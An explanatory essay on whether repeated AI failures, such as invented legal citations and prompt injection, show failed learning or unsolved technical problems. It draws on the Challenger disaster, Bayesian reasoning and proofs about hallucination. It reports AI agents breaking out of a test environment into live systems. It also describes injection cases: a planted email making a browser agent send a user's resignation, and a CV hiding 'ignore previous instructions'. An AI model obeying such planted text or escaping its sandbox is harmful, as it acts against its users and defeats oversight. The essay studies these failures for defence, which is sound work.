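# Whether recurring AI failures show failed learning or unsolved technical problems

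## What a repeated AI failure can show

AI systems built on language models, such as ChatGPT, keep failing in ways the public has known about for years. Researchers, companies, judges and security officials disagree about what the repetition means. Some take it as a sign that developers have grown used to failure or do not care. Others say that nobody yet knows how to remove these failures, that removing the remaining ones would make the products less useful, or that the systems are improving while more people use them.

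In June 2023, a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* whose filing cited judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. By October 2026, a public database of such cases held more than 2,000 court decisions (Ott, 2026, *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work*).

Prompt injection is an attack that makes a model treat text it should only read, such as a web page, as instructions. The attack was named in 2022. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI describes a test in which a user asked its browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

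In July 2026, AI agents (language models connected to tools that let them act) broke out of an OpenAI test environment and into live systems. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, named after the company that hosts AI models. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that concern about scheming models is "no longer hypothetical".

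### How a model writes and what an agent adds

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Training on an enormous amount of writing makes these probabilities good enough to produce fluent and often correct prose. But the basic procedure doesn't include looking up cases in a court register. The model produces an invented case the same way as a real one, with party names and a page number, because legal text usually has that form. A plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

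Prompt injection results from the same procedure. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting tool. The developer writes an instruction to score a CV and puts the candidate's CV after it, and the model receives both as one run of text. A candidate who hides "ignore previous instructions" and a request for approval in the CV may get approved. David C writes that the model doesn't distinguish between instructions and data and only predicts the next token.

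In an agent, software around the model turns some of its output into clicks, keystrokes or commands, then feeds the results back to it as new text. This loop can run for hundreds of steps. A mistake that would have produced a wrong sentence in a chatbot can lead an agent to make a payment or delete a file. An agent also reads far more text written by strangers. OpenAI lists emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and arbitrary web pages among the places where its browser agent may encounter hostile instructions.

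### Counting failures

A recurrence is a failure of a type that was already publicly known when the failure happened. Whether a failure counts as one depends largely on how broadly the type is defined, and someone looking for repetition can usually find it by choosing a broad enough definition. The Hugging Face break-in has many precedents if the type is "an AI system exceeds the limits that people set for it", but far fewer if the type is "agents chain several software exploits to leave a test environment".

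The count is the number of known failures in a period. For invented citations and similar errors in American court filings, Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, gives 11 for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for 2026 up to late July. (Counts can fall too: worldwide the number of cases dropped in the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*.) The rate is failures per use. Exposure is the number of uses, or of attempts by attackers, in which a failure could occur. The three hang together roughly like this:

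count = exposure × rate × share of failures that someone discovers

Suppose people file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in a year, 2 percent of them contain an invented case, and courts notice half of those. Courts would catch 100 briefs. If the rate falls to 1 percent the next year but people file 100,000 such briefs, courts that still notice half would catch 500. The number caught would rise fivefold even though the error rate had halved. Nobody can calculate the error rate for real courts because, as the legal data vendor Vaquill AI (2026) points out, nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

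A model can keep the same error rate per citation and still produce more false citations per brief if it cites more sources. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), reports that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57 percent of its citations on a set of about 100 legal drafting prompts. It also reports that newer models put more citations into each document.

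The residual rate is how many failures per use remain after the chosen safeguards are in place. For example, some legal research tools retrieve real documents and then have a model write from them. Varun Magesh and colleagues reported in a 2025 article that these tools still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent (cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026).

An intrinsic limit is the failure rate that no one can remove while keeping current methods and a useful system. Usefulness is part of the definition because a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would never invent a case but would be useless. The residual rate cannot be lower than the intrinsic limit, but it can be much higher, and measuring it does not show how much of it anyone could remove. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection* summarises an OpenAI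 paper that traces hallucination partly to the way developers score their models. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning credit, while a model that admits it doesn't know earns none, so the scoring rewards guessing. False answers caused by this scoring are not intrinsic, because developers can change the scoring.

### Why it fails, and why anyone uses it there

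People arguing about repeated AI failures often don't separate why a failure exists from why somebody uses the system where that failure does harm.

David C's article is useful because it treats why prompt injection exists and where to use language models as separate questions. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types text into a web form and the site's database runs it as a command. Programmers can eliminate SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart whatever the visitor types. Language models have no such separation, and he thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equally thorough fix. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

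He also passes on a simple design rule from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent that reads emails from strangers would then have no access to tools that one wouldn't give a stranger. The rule doesn't fix the model itself and makes the agent somewhat less convenient, but it is feasible. So even when a problem is technically unsolved, deploying a system that has it can show a failure to learn. For example, a company might know of such an attack and be able to restrict what its next agent can do, but still give it full access to the mailbox.

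Courts have ruled on lawyers' use of AI without settling the technical question. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool but held the lawyers to their duty to check what they file. In October 2026, a Brooklyn judge took the same approach in *Mercante v. Tarzia*. According to Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026), that decision treated an invented citation as a problem of professional responsibility, not technology.

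Asking about use also means asking who should have learned from earlier failures. Willison (2025) writes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he had hoped the publicity of 2023 would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake, a hope he now calls naive. But different people keep making it, many of them representing themselves, and they may never have heard of the earlier cases. By contrast, a developer that sells one model after another has its own record to learn from.

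### Four readings and their remedies

If a repeated failure reflects failed learning, an earlier failure showed that a change was needed, the change was feasible, and those responsible did not make it. They may not have cared enough about the harm, or they may have slid into what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance, in which an organization gradually comes to treat departures from its own safety standard as normal because no disaster has followed. Barkett and colleagues argue for the second explanation and explicitly do not claim that AI developers are indifferent. The organizational remedies they propose are safety staff who can halt a release and do not report to the managers under pressure to ship, and outside investigators who publish their findings. If the problem is indifference, penalties would probably do more than a new reporting line.

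If the failure reflects an intrinsic limit, it recurs because current methods can't prevent it. The remedy is research into other methods. Until that research succeeds, developers can use conventional software to restrict what the model can do, or avoid using the model for some jobs.

A failure reflects a chosen trade-off when someone could make it less frequent but has judged that doing so would cost too much money or lose too much usefulness or speed. OpenAI, for example, describes its agent mode as a trade-off because the mode is powerful but "expands the security threat surface". There may be nothing to repair if the people harmed accepted the trade-off, but if they had no say in it, the remedy is to change who decides or who pays for the harm.

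In the most hopeful interpretation, learning is lowering the failure rate, but the number of failures still rises because exposure is growing faster than the rate is falling. That would call for better measurement, especially of exposure, and more of whatever is already working.

All four can be true of one failure. A residual rate of 6 percent might consist of one percentage point that nobody can remove, three that the company accepted to keep its product helpful, and two that have a known but unused fix. The rate might also have been 12 percent a year earlier.

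Confusing these explanations leads to bad decisions. A regulator who mistakes an intrinsic limit for negligence will impose fines and reorganizations that cannot lower the failure rate. Mistaking negligence for an intrinsic limit is probably worse, because it excuses whoever left the fix unused. A customer who mistakes hidden learning for stagnation may abandon a system just as it becomes safe enough to use.

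Confusing failed learning with an unsolved technical problem does the most harm to anyone who plans to correct AI by trial and error. OpenAI takes roughly this approach to defending its browser agent, testing real systems hard, reacting to failures and shipping fixes. SQL injection is an encouraging precedent. By David C's account, those attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of break-ins and data leaks led developers to better defaults, so the flaw is now rare on websites. Trial and error works only if people change something after a failure and the change lowers the failure rate. If learning has failed, people don't make the change. If the technology has an intrinsic limit, changes stop lowering the rate, and further trials only show how low it can go. The method also requires failures small enough to survive. Barkett and colleagues warn that a sufficiently large AI failure might be beyond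 recovery, or too obscure for anyone to draw a lesson from it. Someone who mistakes a run of minor failures for learning in progress could discover the error through a failure of that size.

### How little repetition proves

It is tempting to let the repetition itself settle the matter, but the arithmetic gives it very little weight. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Say that a known failure has a probability of 0.95 of happening again if developers have failed to learn, and of 0.90 if the problem is technically unsolved. Then

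0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

and seeing the failure again multiplies the odds in favour of failed learning by about 1.06. A person who began at even odds would move from 50 percent to a little over 51.

These probabilities are invented, but it is hard to choose values that differ much from each other, because heavy use makes repetition nearly certain whatever the explanation. A system used 100 million times with a failure rate of one in a million has 100 expected failures. If the developer learns very well and prevents 95 percent of them, five are still expected. If the failures are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − e⁻⁵, or about 99.3 percent.

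Critics point to hundreds of repetitions, but these are not independent. Ten independent observations of the kind above would multiply the odds by about 1.7. Once a failure has come back several times despite the publicity, though, both explanations predict the next return with near certainty, so that return adds almost no evidence. Barkett and colleagues, who lean toward failed learning, acknowledge that their own evidence, the departures of safety researchers and the revisions of company safety policies, fits both normalization of deviance and organizations learning under difficult conditions.

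Evidence shifts the odds more when it is much likelier under one explanation than the other. The clearest example is a fix that was known and affordable but not used. If we assume that investigators would find this with probability 0.6 under failed learning and 0.1 under an intrinsic limit, the likelihood ratio is 6. Finding it would then raise the probability of failed learning from 50 to 86 percent. A deliberate trade-off could also explain why the fix was not used, so investigators would still need to know whether anyone considered that trade-off at the time.

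Differences in failure rates are the most direct evidence on whether a failure is an intrinsic limit. If two companies use the same methods for equally useful products, and one has a failure rate of 1 percent and the other 6 percent, at least five of the second company's six percentage points are not intrinsic. A rate that falls over the years on a comparable test supports the view that companies are learning, even if failures still recur. A rate that stays level at every company despite serious effort looks more like an intrinsic limit.

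The timing of a company's limit on failures helps show whether it made a deliberate trade-off or gradually came to accept the failures as normal. A company that made a deliberate choice should be able to produce a limit that it set before the failures and kept to afterwards. If it raised the limit after failures exceeded it, normalization of deviance is the more likely explanation. Barkett and colleagues propose a similar test for safety policies, in which revisions suggest learning if they follow new safety information and normalization if they follow competitive events. They call this only a partial test, which seems right, since a company may also loosen a limit because it found the danger was smaller than it feared.

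## The view that repetition shows failed learning

People who see repeated AI failures as failed learning often take their explanation from the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The shuttle's solid rocket boosters were built in segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. Extracts from the official report in the Los Angeles Times (1986) trace the break-up to hot gas that leaked through a joint in the right-hand booster.

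NASA had known about damaged O-rings for years. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that managers at NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognise the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. It also accused NASA managers of breaking internal rules.

Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident as an example of misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she describes picking the three most controversial alleged rule violations, checking them against NASA's procedures and finding that the managers had followed the rules. She threw out her hypothesis in the thirteenth month of the project and started again, reconstructing nearly a decade of decisions from NASA's documents. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, attributes the accident to a mistake and coins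 the term "normalization of deviance" for the process that led people to make it.

### How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings

Engineers had predicted that the booster joints would show no damage. When they found an eroded O-ring after a flight, they first treated it as a sign of danger. They looked for the cause, fixed it, and used tests and calculations to judge how much erosion the joint could withstand. Once satisfied, they classed the damage as an "acceptable risk" and took their analysis to the Flight Readiness Review, a series of formal meetings where people from outside the group looked for flaws in it. Reviewers approved the flight, and the shuttle came back.

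Each safe return changed how people judged the next case. Engineers had set a numerical standard for erosion when they first accepted it, and a successful flight made that standard a precedent. They then compared new damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original expectation of no damage. When worse damage appeared, they repeated the same steps and accepted more. Vaughan calls this process "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

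The individual steps looked sensible, partly because the repairs seemed to work. Engineers added heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and the shuttle kept returning. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* says the second O-ring held whenever gas got past the first. Several flights without damage would follow a repair, so the next eroded ring looked like a new problem. Stopping to investigate properly was also expensive, because Congress had backed the shuttle on the promise that it would largely pay for itself by carrying commercial satellites.

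Following the rules gave people more confidence than it should have. In 1985, after a flight with extensive O-ring damage, NASA placed a "Launch Constraint" on the boosters. The manager in charge waived it before each of the remaining flights that year without fixing the joint. Commission members thought he had ignored a safety rule. Vaughan found that a waiver was a signed document issued only after an extra review, so the waivers showed NASA's procedure working as designed.

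On the evening before the launch, 34 people in three places discussed the cold weather by telephone. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching, but their hastily prepared charts contained errors, and NASA managers attacked them harshly. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. The temperature at launch was 36 degrees Fahrenheit, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. The O-rings had shown heat damage on only four of the 21 launches at 61 degrees or above, but on every colder launch. The engineers had the data for this comparison but didn't make it, and two investigators, neither of them an engineer, made it after the accident.

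Vaughan may be too kind to NASA in places. The Commission emphasized a memo in which Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned of "catastrophe" six months before the accident. She replies that "catastrophe" was an official category covering more than 700 shuttle parts, and that Boisjoly had agreed the boosters were an acceptable risk. But Boisjoly opens the memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, by saying he wants management to be "fully aware of the seriousness" of the erosion. He also says the policy of flying "without fear of failure" while looking for a solution was mistaken. These passages are hard to read as routine, and they suggest that at least one insider could still see that something had gone wrong.

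### Drift and indifference

The usual alternative to Vaughan's account is what scholars of corporate crime call the "amoral calculator" model. In this model, managers know that an action is harmful or illegal, compare the gain with the likely penalty, and go ahead if the gain is larger. Indifference to AI failures is close to this. The decision-maker knows of a failure and a feasible remedy but doesn't act because the harm matters too little to them.

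Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, gives the example of Ford executives who weighed the cost of redesigning the Pinto against a money value for the deaths they expected if they left it alone. But she also reports that Grabosky analyzed 17 cases of misconduct in public organizations and found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Companies under commercial pressure might calculate more than public agencies do, and Vaughan allows that many decisions may fit the rational choice model.

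The records should look different under the two explanations. A calculating manager may leave a document that estimates the cost of the harm in money. People who have normalized a failure leave analyses in which they sincerely conclude that there is little harm. NASA's files mostly contain analyses of the second kind, and the engineers who opposed the final launch had themselves written the earlier assessments in favour of flying.

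A NASA booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because a booster would sink if its parachute failed, and boosters were expensive to lose. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said. He hadn't decided that the astronauts' lives mattered little, but money determined which problem got his attention, and the result was much the same as if he had.

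### The argument applied to AI

Barkett and colleagues transfer Vaughan's account to the companies building the most advanced AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Organizations full of competent, well-meaning people have drifted into disaster through four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and erosion of independent oversight.
2. All four mechanisms now operate in AI development.
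3. Safety teams, model tests and published safety policies don't reliably stop the drift, because it works through those same procedures.
4. AI developers are therefore predisposed to drift toward serious failure, whatever their intentions.

The conclusion is about catastrophes, so applying it to invented citations or hijacked browser agents takes a further step. On this reading, these everyday failures correspond to the eroded O-rings, because each one that passes without lasting damage makes the next easier to accept.

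Production pressure means deadlines and competition make safety work look like an obstacle. At NASA it reversed the burden of proof, so that people who wanted to delay a launch had to show it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues say the same has happened in AI because a few companies are racing each other and the United States is racing China. This is plausible but thinly supported. Of the four works they cite for the reversed burden of proof, three were published between 2014 and 2018, before today's chatbots existed.

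False assurance from past success means taking the absence of disaster as proof of safety. Barkett and colleagues call this logically invalid, which goes a little too far, since safe flights are some evidence of safety. They are just weak evidence. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If every launch had carried a 12 percent chance of disaster, the probability of 24 safe ones in a row would still have been

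0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.047

or about 5 percent. So the record could rule out very high risks and not much else, and it covered only the conditions in which the shuttle had flown. AI companies have far better statistics on ordinary use, with enormous numbers of conversations to count. But a new model is a new design, and an attacker can choose conditions that nobody has tried before. Barkett and colleagues worry that when a model passes its tests and causes no incident after release, developers take this to vindicate both the model and the tests.

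Structural secrecy occurs when hierarchy and division of labour keep people from understanding a danger, even when no one is hiding it. Barkett and colleagues illustrate it with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators had got used to handling small anomalies with informal workarounds, which they didn't report systematically. When a relief valve stuck open, they faced contradictory readings that nobody had trained them for. In AI, Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers such as Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who left OpenAI and criticised it publicly.

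Some kinds of secrecy could help explain even failures that newspapers have covered for years. Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring damage and that the question was how they defined the risk. At the lowest level of review, engineers argued for a day over thick packets of charts. By the time the subject reached the top, it took up two pages and ten minutes, and the ambiguity was gone. An AI executive could similarly know that an agent is open to attack but see only a summary describing the risk as managed.

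The Boeing 737 MAX is the example of erosion of independent oversight. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software relying on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing employees had carried out much of the safety certification on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' objections. AI companies have the same conflict of interest, because they write, run and enforce most of their own safety tests. The word "erosion" doesn't quite fit AI, though, because the industry never had a strong regulator.

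### Products with a known weakness

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to products that companies ship despite knowing that attackers can manipulate them. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes and endorses his essay. Rehberger starts from the premise that a language model will not consistently follow its instructions, especially when an attacker can feed it text. Companies nevertheless let its output trigger consequential actions. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they become less careful or drop human checks. In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

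That confusion is more dangerous here than it was at NASA. Every launch exposed the O-rings to hot gas, which tested the joint at least somewhat. But an AI product can go a year without a serious attack because no capable criminal has tried. It has then barely been tested, so a low count of attacks is almost no evidence of how often one would succeed.

Willison had long worried about a related problem. He asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case in which it causes real economic harm. He is describing the conditions in which people drift, but he also concedes that the harm up to late 2025 had been modest, which a developer could cite as a reason for having shipped.

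The comparison with Challenger also holds only if companies loosened their checks over time. If a company gave its first agent full access to users' email and never asked a person to approve anything, it made a bad decision at the outset rather than loosening its checks gradually.

### Was there a standard to depart from?

*IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, by Schneier, quotes a definition of normalization of deviance, credited to Vaughan, in which people far exceed "their own rules for the elementary safety". AI is so young that such rules may not exist. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this and say that without a mature standard, whatever the industry does becomes the baseline, which they think makes the danger worse. They may well be right, but the lack of a standard also weakens the diagnosis, because people cannot depart from a standard that nobody has set.

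NASA faced a similar difficulty. The shuttle had no precedent, and engineers worked out many of their rules as they went along. But they started with a definite expectation that the joints would not erode, so Vaughan could compare later decisions against it.

AI developers had a comparable norm for prompt injection. Long before ChatGPT, programmers had learned from SQL injection to keep a stranger's input from acting as a command. A company that lets an agent read strangers' emails and also gives it full access to the mailbox is departing from a lesson that its own security staff would recognise. The charge of failed learning is harder to support for hallucination. No earlier norm limited how often a machine that writes free text on any subject might be wrong, and a developer can't have exceeded a limit it never set. Companies' own safety policies sometimes contain limits, which is why Barkett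 and colleagues want to test their theory on how those policies change.

### What disasters can prove

Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms operate, not how often they end in failure. If 1,000 organizations run risky technology, all with deadlines and a division of labour, and 10 suffer a disaster, someone who studies those 10 will find deadlines and divided labour every time. The other 990 have them too, so finding them in an AI company doesn't indicate whether it will suffer a disaster. Vaughan herself describes the relationships that concealed the O-ring problem as "conditions common to all organizations".

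To show that the pattern is general, Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies from the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries, which found evidence of these dynamics in every sector. But the review examined how researchers had applied the concept of normalization of deviance, and researchers who look for it in a risky industry will usually find some. A better test would compare organizations that failed with others that were under similar pressure and did not.

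Timing also makes the theory hard to test. Barkett and colleagues admit that the full evidence for this kind of drift exists only after the disaster, and that they "cannot offer a smoking gun". Supporters could count a catastrophe at an AI company as a successful prediction, and if none occurs, they could say that it hasn't happened yet.

### Engineers who repeat their mistakes

For *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues interviewed 10 engineers in the flight software department of a national space research centre, which supports around 15 missions. They chose the organization because they expected it to be good at learning from failure, not because it had suffered a disaster. But all 10 engineers said they had faced the same kinds of problem more than once. One recalled a project manager calling, apparently in tears, because a satellite wouldn't start.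 The engineer recognised the fault at once because someone had fixed it three months earlier.

Most of the engineers blamed the lack of any routine for learning. They fixed problems one at a time and rarely wrote down anything general. Knowledge stayed in the heads of senior colleagues, one of whom everybody consulted, and was lost when people changed jobs. The centre had pages for recording lessons, but few people read them. Its software guidelines were 150 or 200 pages long, and nobody knew them by heart. Everyone complained of too little time. After one group wrote a short guide to a recurring problem, covering what to do and what to avoid, the problem stopped.

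The engineers repeated failures because they had no reliable way to remember earlier ones. They minded the repetition, and some found it exasperating. Indifference and gradually declining standards played little part, so forgetting is another way that learning can fail.

The study is small, and its design doesn't allow a firm conclusion about causes. Two of the 10 interviewees were co-authors who had supervised the lead author's internship at the centre and drawn up the list of people to interview. Their only part in the analysis was giving feedback. Five pilot interviews at other organizations gave similar results, but the researchers found those interviewees through their own contacts. Nobody counted how often failures recurred or compared this department with one that kept better records. The engineers' belief that better routines would have prevented the repeats is informed and probably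 right, but the researchers didn't test it.

Forgetting can't explain the best-known AI failures, since no one at an AI company can have forgotten that models invent sources. It might explain smaller ones, such as a team reintroducing a flaw that another team had already fixed. Several engineers said in interviews that the centre's hardware teams took failures more seriously because hardware mistakes are expensive to undo, while software can always be updated. This may apply more directly to AI, since AI products are also easy to update, which could reduce the pressure to learn.

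### An unsolved problem and a bad decision

The O-rings also show why it can be a mistake to treat failed learning and unsolved problems as alternatives. The joint was an unsolved problem, since engineers knew that the boosters worked but, in Vaughan's account, did not understand why they worked as they did. NASA also repeatedly put off a permanent fix, spending scarce money on problems it considered more serious. But even with the best intentions, nobody could have produced a sound joint in time for a launch the next month.

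But NASA didn't have to keep flying. It could have stopped until it had redesigned the joint, or refused to launch in the cold, as Thiokol's engineers recommended the evening before the launch. It could have set a minimum launch temperature using data from earlier launches, without a new theory of the joint. The engineering problem explains why the O-rings eroded, but people were on board when one failed because NASA hadn't learned from those launches. The same distinction applies to prompt injection, because a developer that can't stop the attacks can still limit what its agent can access.

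NASA's later history offers a clearer case of failed learning. In 2003, it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting another anomaly, debris from foam insulation. According to *System Effects*, an essay by Vaughan, the official investigators traced both accidents to the same layers of NASA's organization, including the way managers and engineers had come to treat the anomalies they saw as normal. Foam and rubber seals have little in common technically, so a single unsolved engineering problem can't explain both accidents. AI failures are harder to separate in this way, because invented citations and hijacked agents both arise from models that predict the next token. The persistence of both could reflect the technology as easily as the companies.

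### When "it is intrinsic" becomes an excuse

In 2005, Philippe Baumard and William Starbuck described managers who blame failures on outside causes. The booster engineers did something similar when they blamed each eroded ring on "local conditions", meaning some peculiarity of that flight. At the space centre, the most senior engineer partly blamed inexperienced newcomers. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues saw this as covering up the lack of a proper way to pass on knowledge.

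If people treat every failure as a fluke, they see nothing general to change and carry on as before. Calling the failures intrinsic can have the same effect, even though it traces them all to one deep cause instead of to chance, because people who believe failure is inevitable see nothing worth changing.

NASA's 1981 document *The Acceptable Risk Process* stated that the shuttle was experimental, that some risk would remain after engineers had done everything possible, and that they then had to decide whether to accept that risk. All of this was true, and NASA followed this same procedure when it came to accept O-ring erosion.

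Whether the claim is correct doesn't settle whether someone is using it as an excuse. What they do next is better evidence. David C doubted that prompt injection could be completely fixed, so he advised against using language models for some jobs. A developer that shares those doubts but gives its next agent wider access, with no new restrictions, is not acting on them.

### The developers' answer

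AI developers have a good reply to part of this argument. Barkett and colleagues concede that the AI safety community knows much more about its risks than NASA, Boeing or the nuclear regulators did at a comparable stage. Large developers employ substantial safety teams, and several are among the most prominent in describing the dangers. Barkett and colleagues respond that awareness doesn't prevent drift while the organizational structure stays the same, but they admit this is "easier to assert than to verify empirically".

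Developers can also say that continuing to operate with known flaws is how they learn. A shuttle launch risked seven lives, while most wrong answers from a chatbot waste a few minutes. Tolerating minor failures makes sense if each one leads to an improvement, and OpenAI tries to achieve this by repeatedly attacking its own browser agent and shipping fixes. If every release with a known flaw counted as deviance, nearly all software would qualify. Barkett and colleagues accept that the departures and policy changes critics cite also fit this account.

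But NASA's booster engineers could have said much the same. They examined the damage after each flight, found a cause, fixed it and flew again, and for a while the fixes appeared to work. They had not agreed on a point at which they would stop. Despite its name, the Launch Constraint of 1985 required only another review.

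## The view that hallucination is built into current methods

Some researchers argue that the usual way of training a language model leads to false statements even when the training text contains no errors. If so, repeated hallucination need not mean that anyone failed to learn. The researchers support this view with mathematical proofs, but how far the results apply to real products depends on the assumptions used.

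Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit it to a very large body of text, so that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in the text. This produces a base model. In post-training, they adjust the base model to follow instructions and make fewer errors. The statistical proofs concern base models, but the public mostly uses models that have gone through both stages.

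### Predicting text and stating facts

Kalai and Vempala began the statistical argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) by pointing out a conflict between predicting text and stating facts. Their example is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well has to give them some probability. But one that the model makes up will almost certainly be false, because few of the possible combinations of person, food, place and day ever happened.

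The proof applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in ordinary text with that same probability, on average. Kalai and Vempala also assume that every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. They further assume that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that nobody could work them out from a rule, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others.

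Under these conditions, the model's hallucination rate is at least close to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If half of all posts about lunch appear once, about half of what the model writes about lunch will be false. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Developers were already using post-training to reduce it, though this made their models less calibrated.

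### The computability argument

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use computability theory to reach a more sweeping conclusion. They treat a language model as a program that gives an output for every input, and they imagine a computable function f that gives the one correct answer to every question. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question differently from f.

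The proof uses a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It puts all current models in one endless numbered list, with each stage of each model's training as a separate entry, and all possible questions in another. It then defines f, the function that gives the correct answers, so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. If f's answer to each question n instead differs from the answers of all models from 1 to n, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. The same construction works against any single computable model, however large.

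The proof is sound, but we can learn very little from it about how often models get ordinary questions wrong. Its f is constructed only to contradict the models on the list, and there is no reason to think that case law or people's birthdays follow such a function. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities, and recalling a court case is surely one of those. Their examples of tasks beyond current models include listing every string of a given length that uses only two characters, which has little practical use for chatbot users. At a length of 50, the list would have more than a quadrillion entries.

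Infinitely many errors can also be compatible with a long-run error rate of zero. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves this in a related setting, where an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce new valid strings. For some collections of languages, no algorithm can keep the total number of errors finite, but one can make the error rate fall to zero. For another collection, no algorithm can guarantee any rate below 100 percent. So the rate depends on what the algorithm has to learn, and it can't be inferred from a proof that errors never stop. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), an earlier reply to the computability argument, makes much the same point in its title.

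Xu and colleagues also assume that the model learns f only from examples of questions with their answers. They say that their theorem doesn't apply when a model can consult an outside database, and that a model doesn't hallucinate if it never answers. Their claim that hallucination is inevitable therefore applies to a system that tries to answer every kind of question from its training alone.

### From writing statements to judging them

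In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the statistical argument to models that respond to prompts and sometimes say "I don't know". Their central idea is that writing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Anyone who writes only true dates must in effect reject the false ones, which is impossible if true and false dates look alike.

The simplest version of their argument leaves out prompts and has four steps:

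1. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Assume that the training text contains only valid statements.
2. Set up a yes-or-no test, called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random from E.
3. Use the language model to take the test. Mark a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise.
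4. Compare the wrong marks on this test with the errors the model makes when it writes.

The comparison gives a lower bound on the writing errors:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of items on the Is-It-Valid test that the model marks wrongly.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and of errors, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
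- δ (delta) measures miscalibration. Take all the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. They make up some share of the model's own output and some share of the text it is meant to imitate, and δ is the difference between the two shares.

The proof deals separately with the two ways the model can mark an item wrongly. If the model marks an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, while the test includes it with probability 1/(2|E|). The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to its error rate on the test.

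If the model marks a valid statement as an error, it has given that statement a low probability. A calibrated model gives its low-probability statements about as much total probability as they have in real text. The valid statements among them can't account for much of this total, because each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest has to go to errors.

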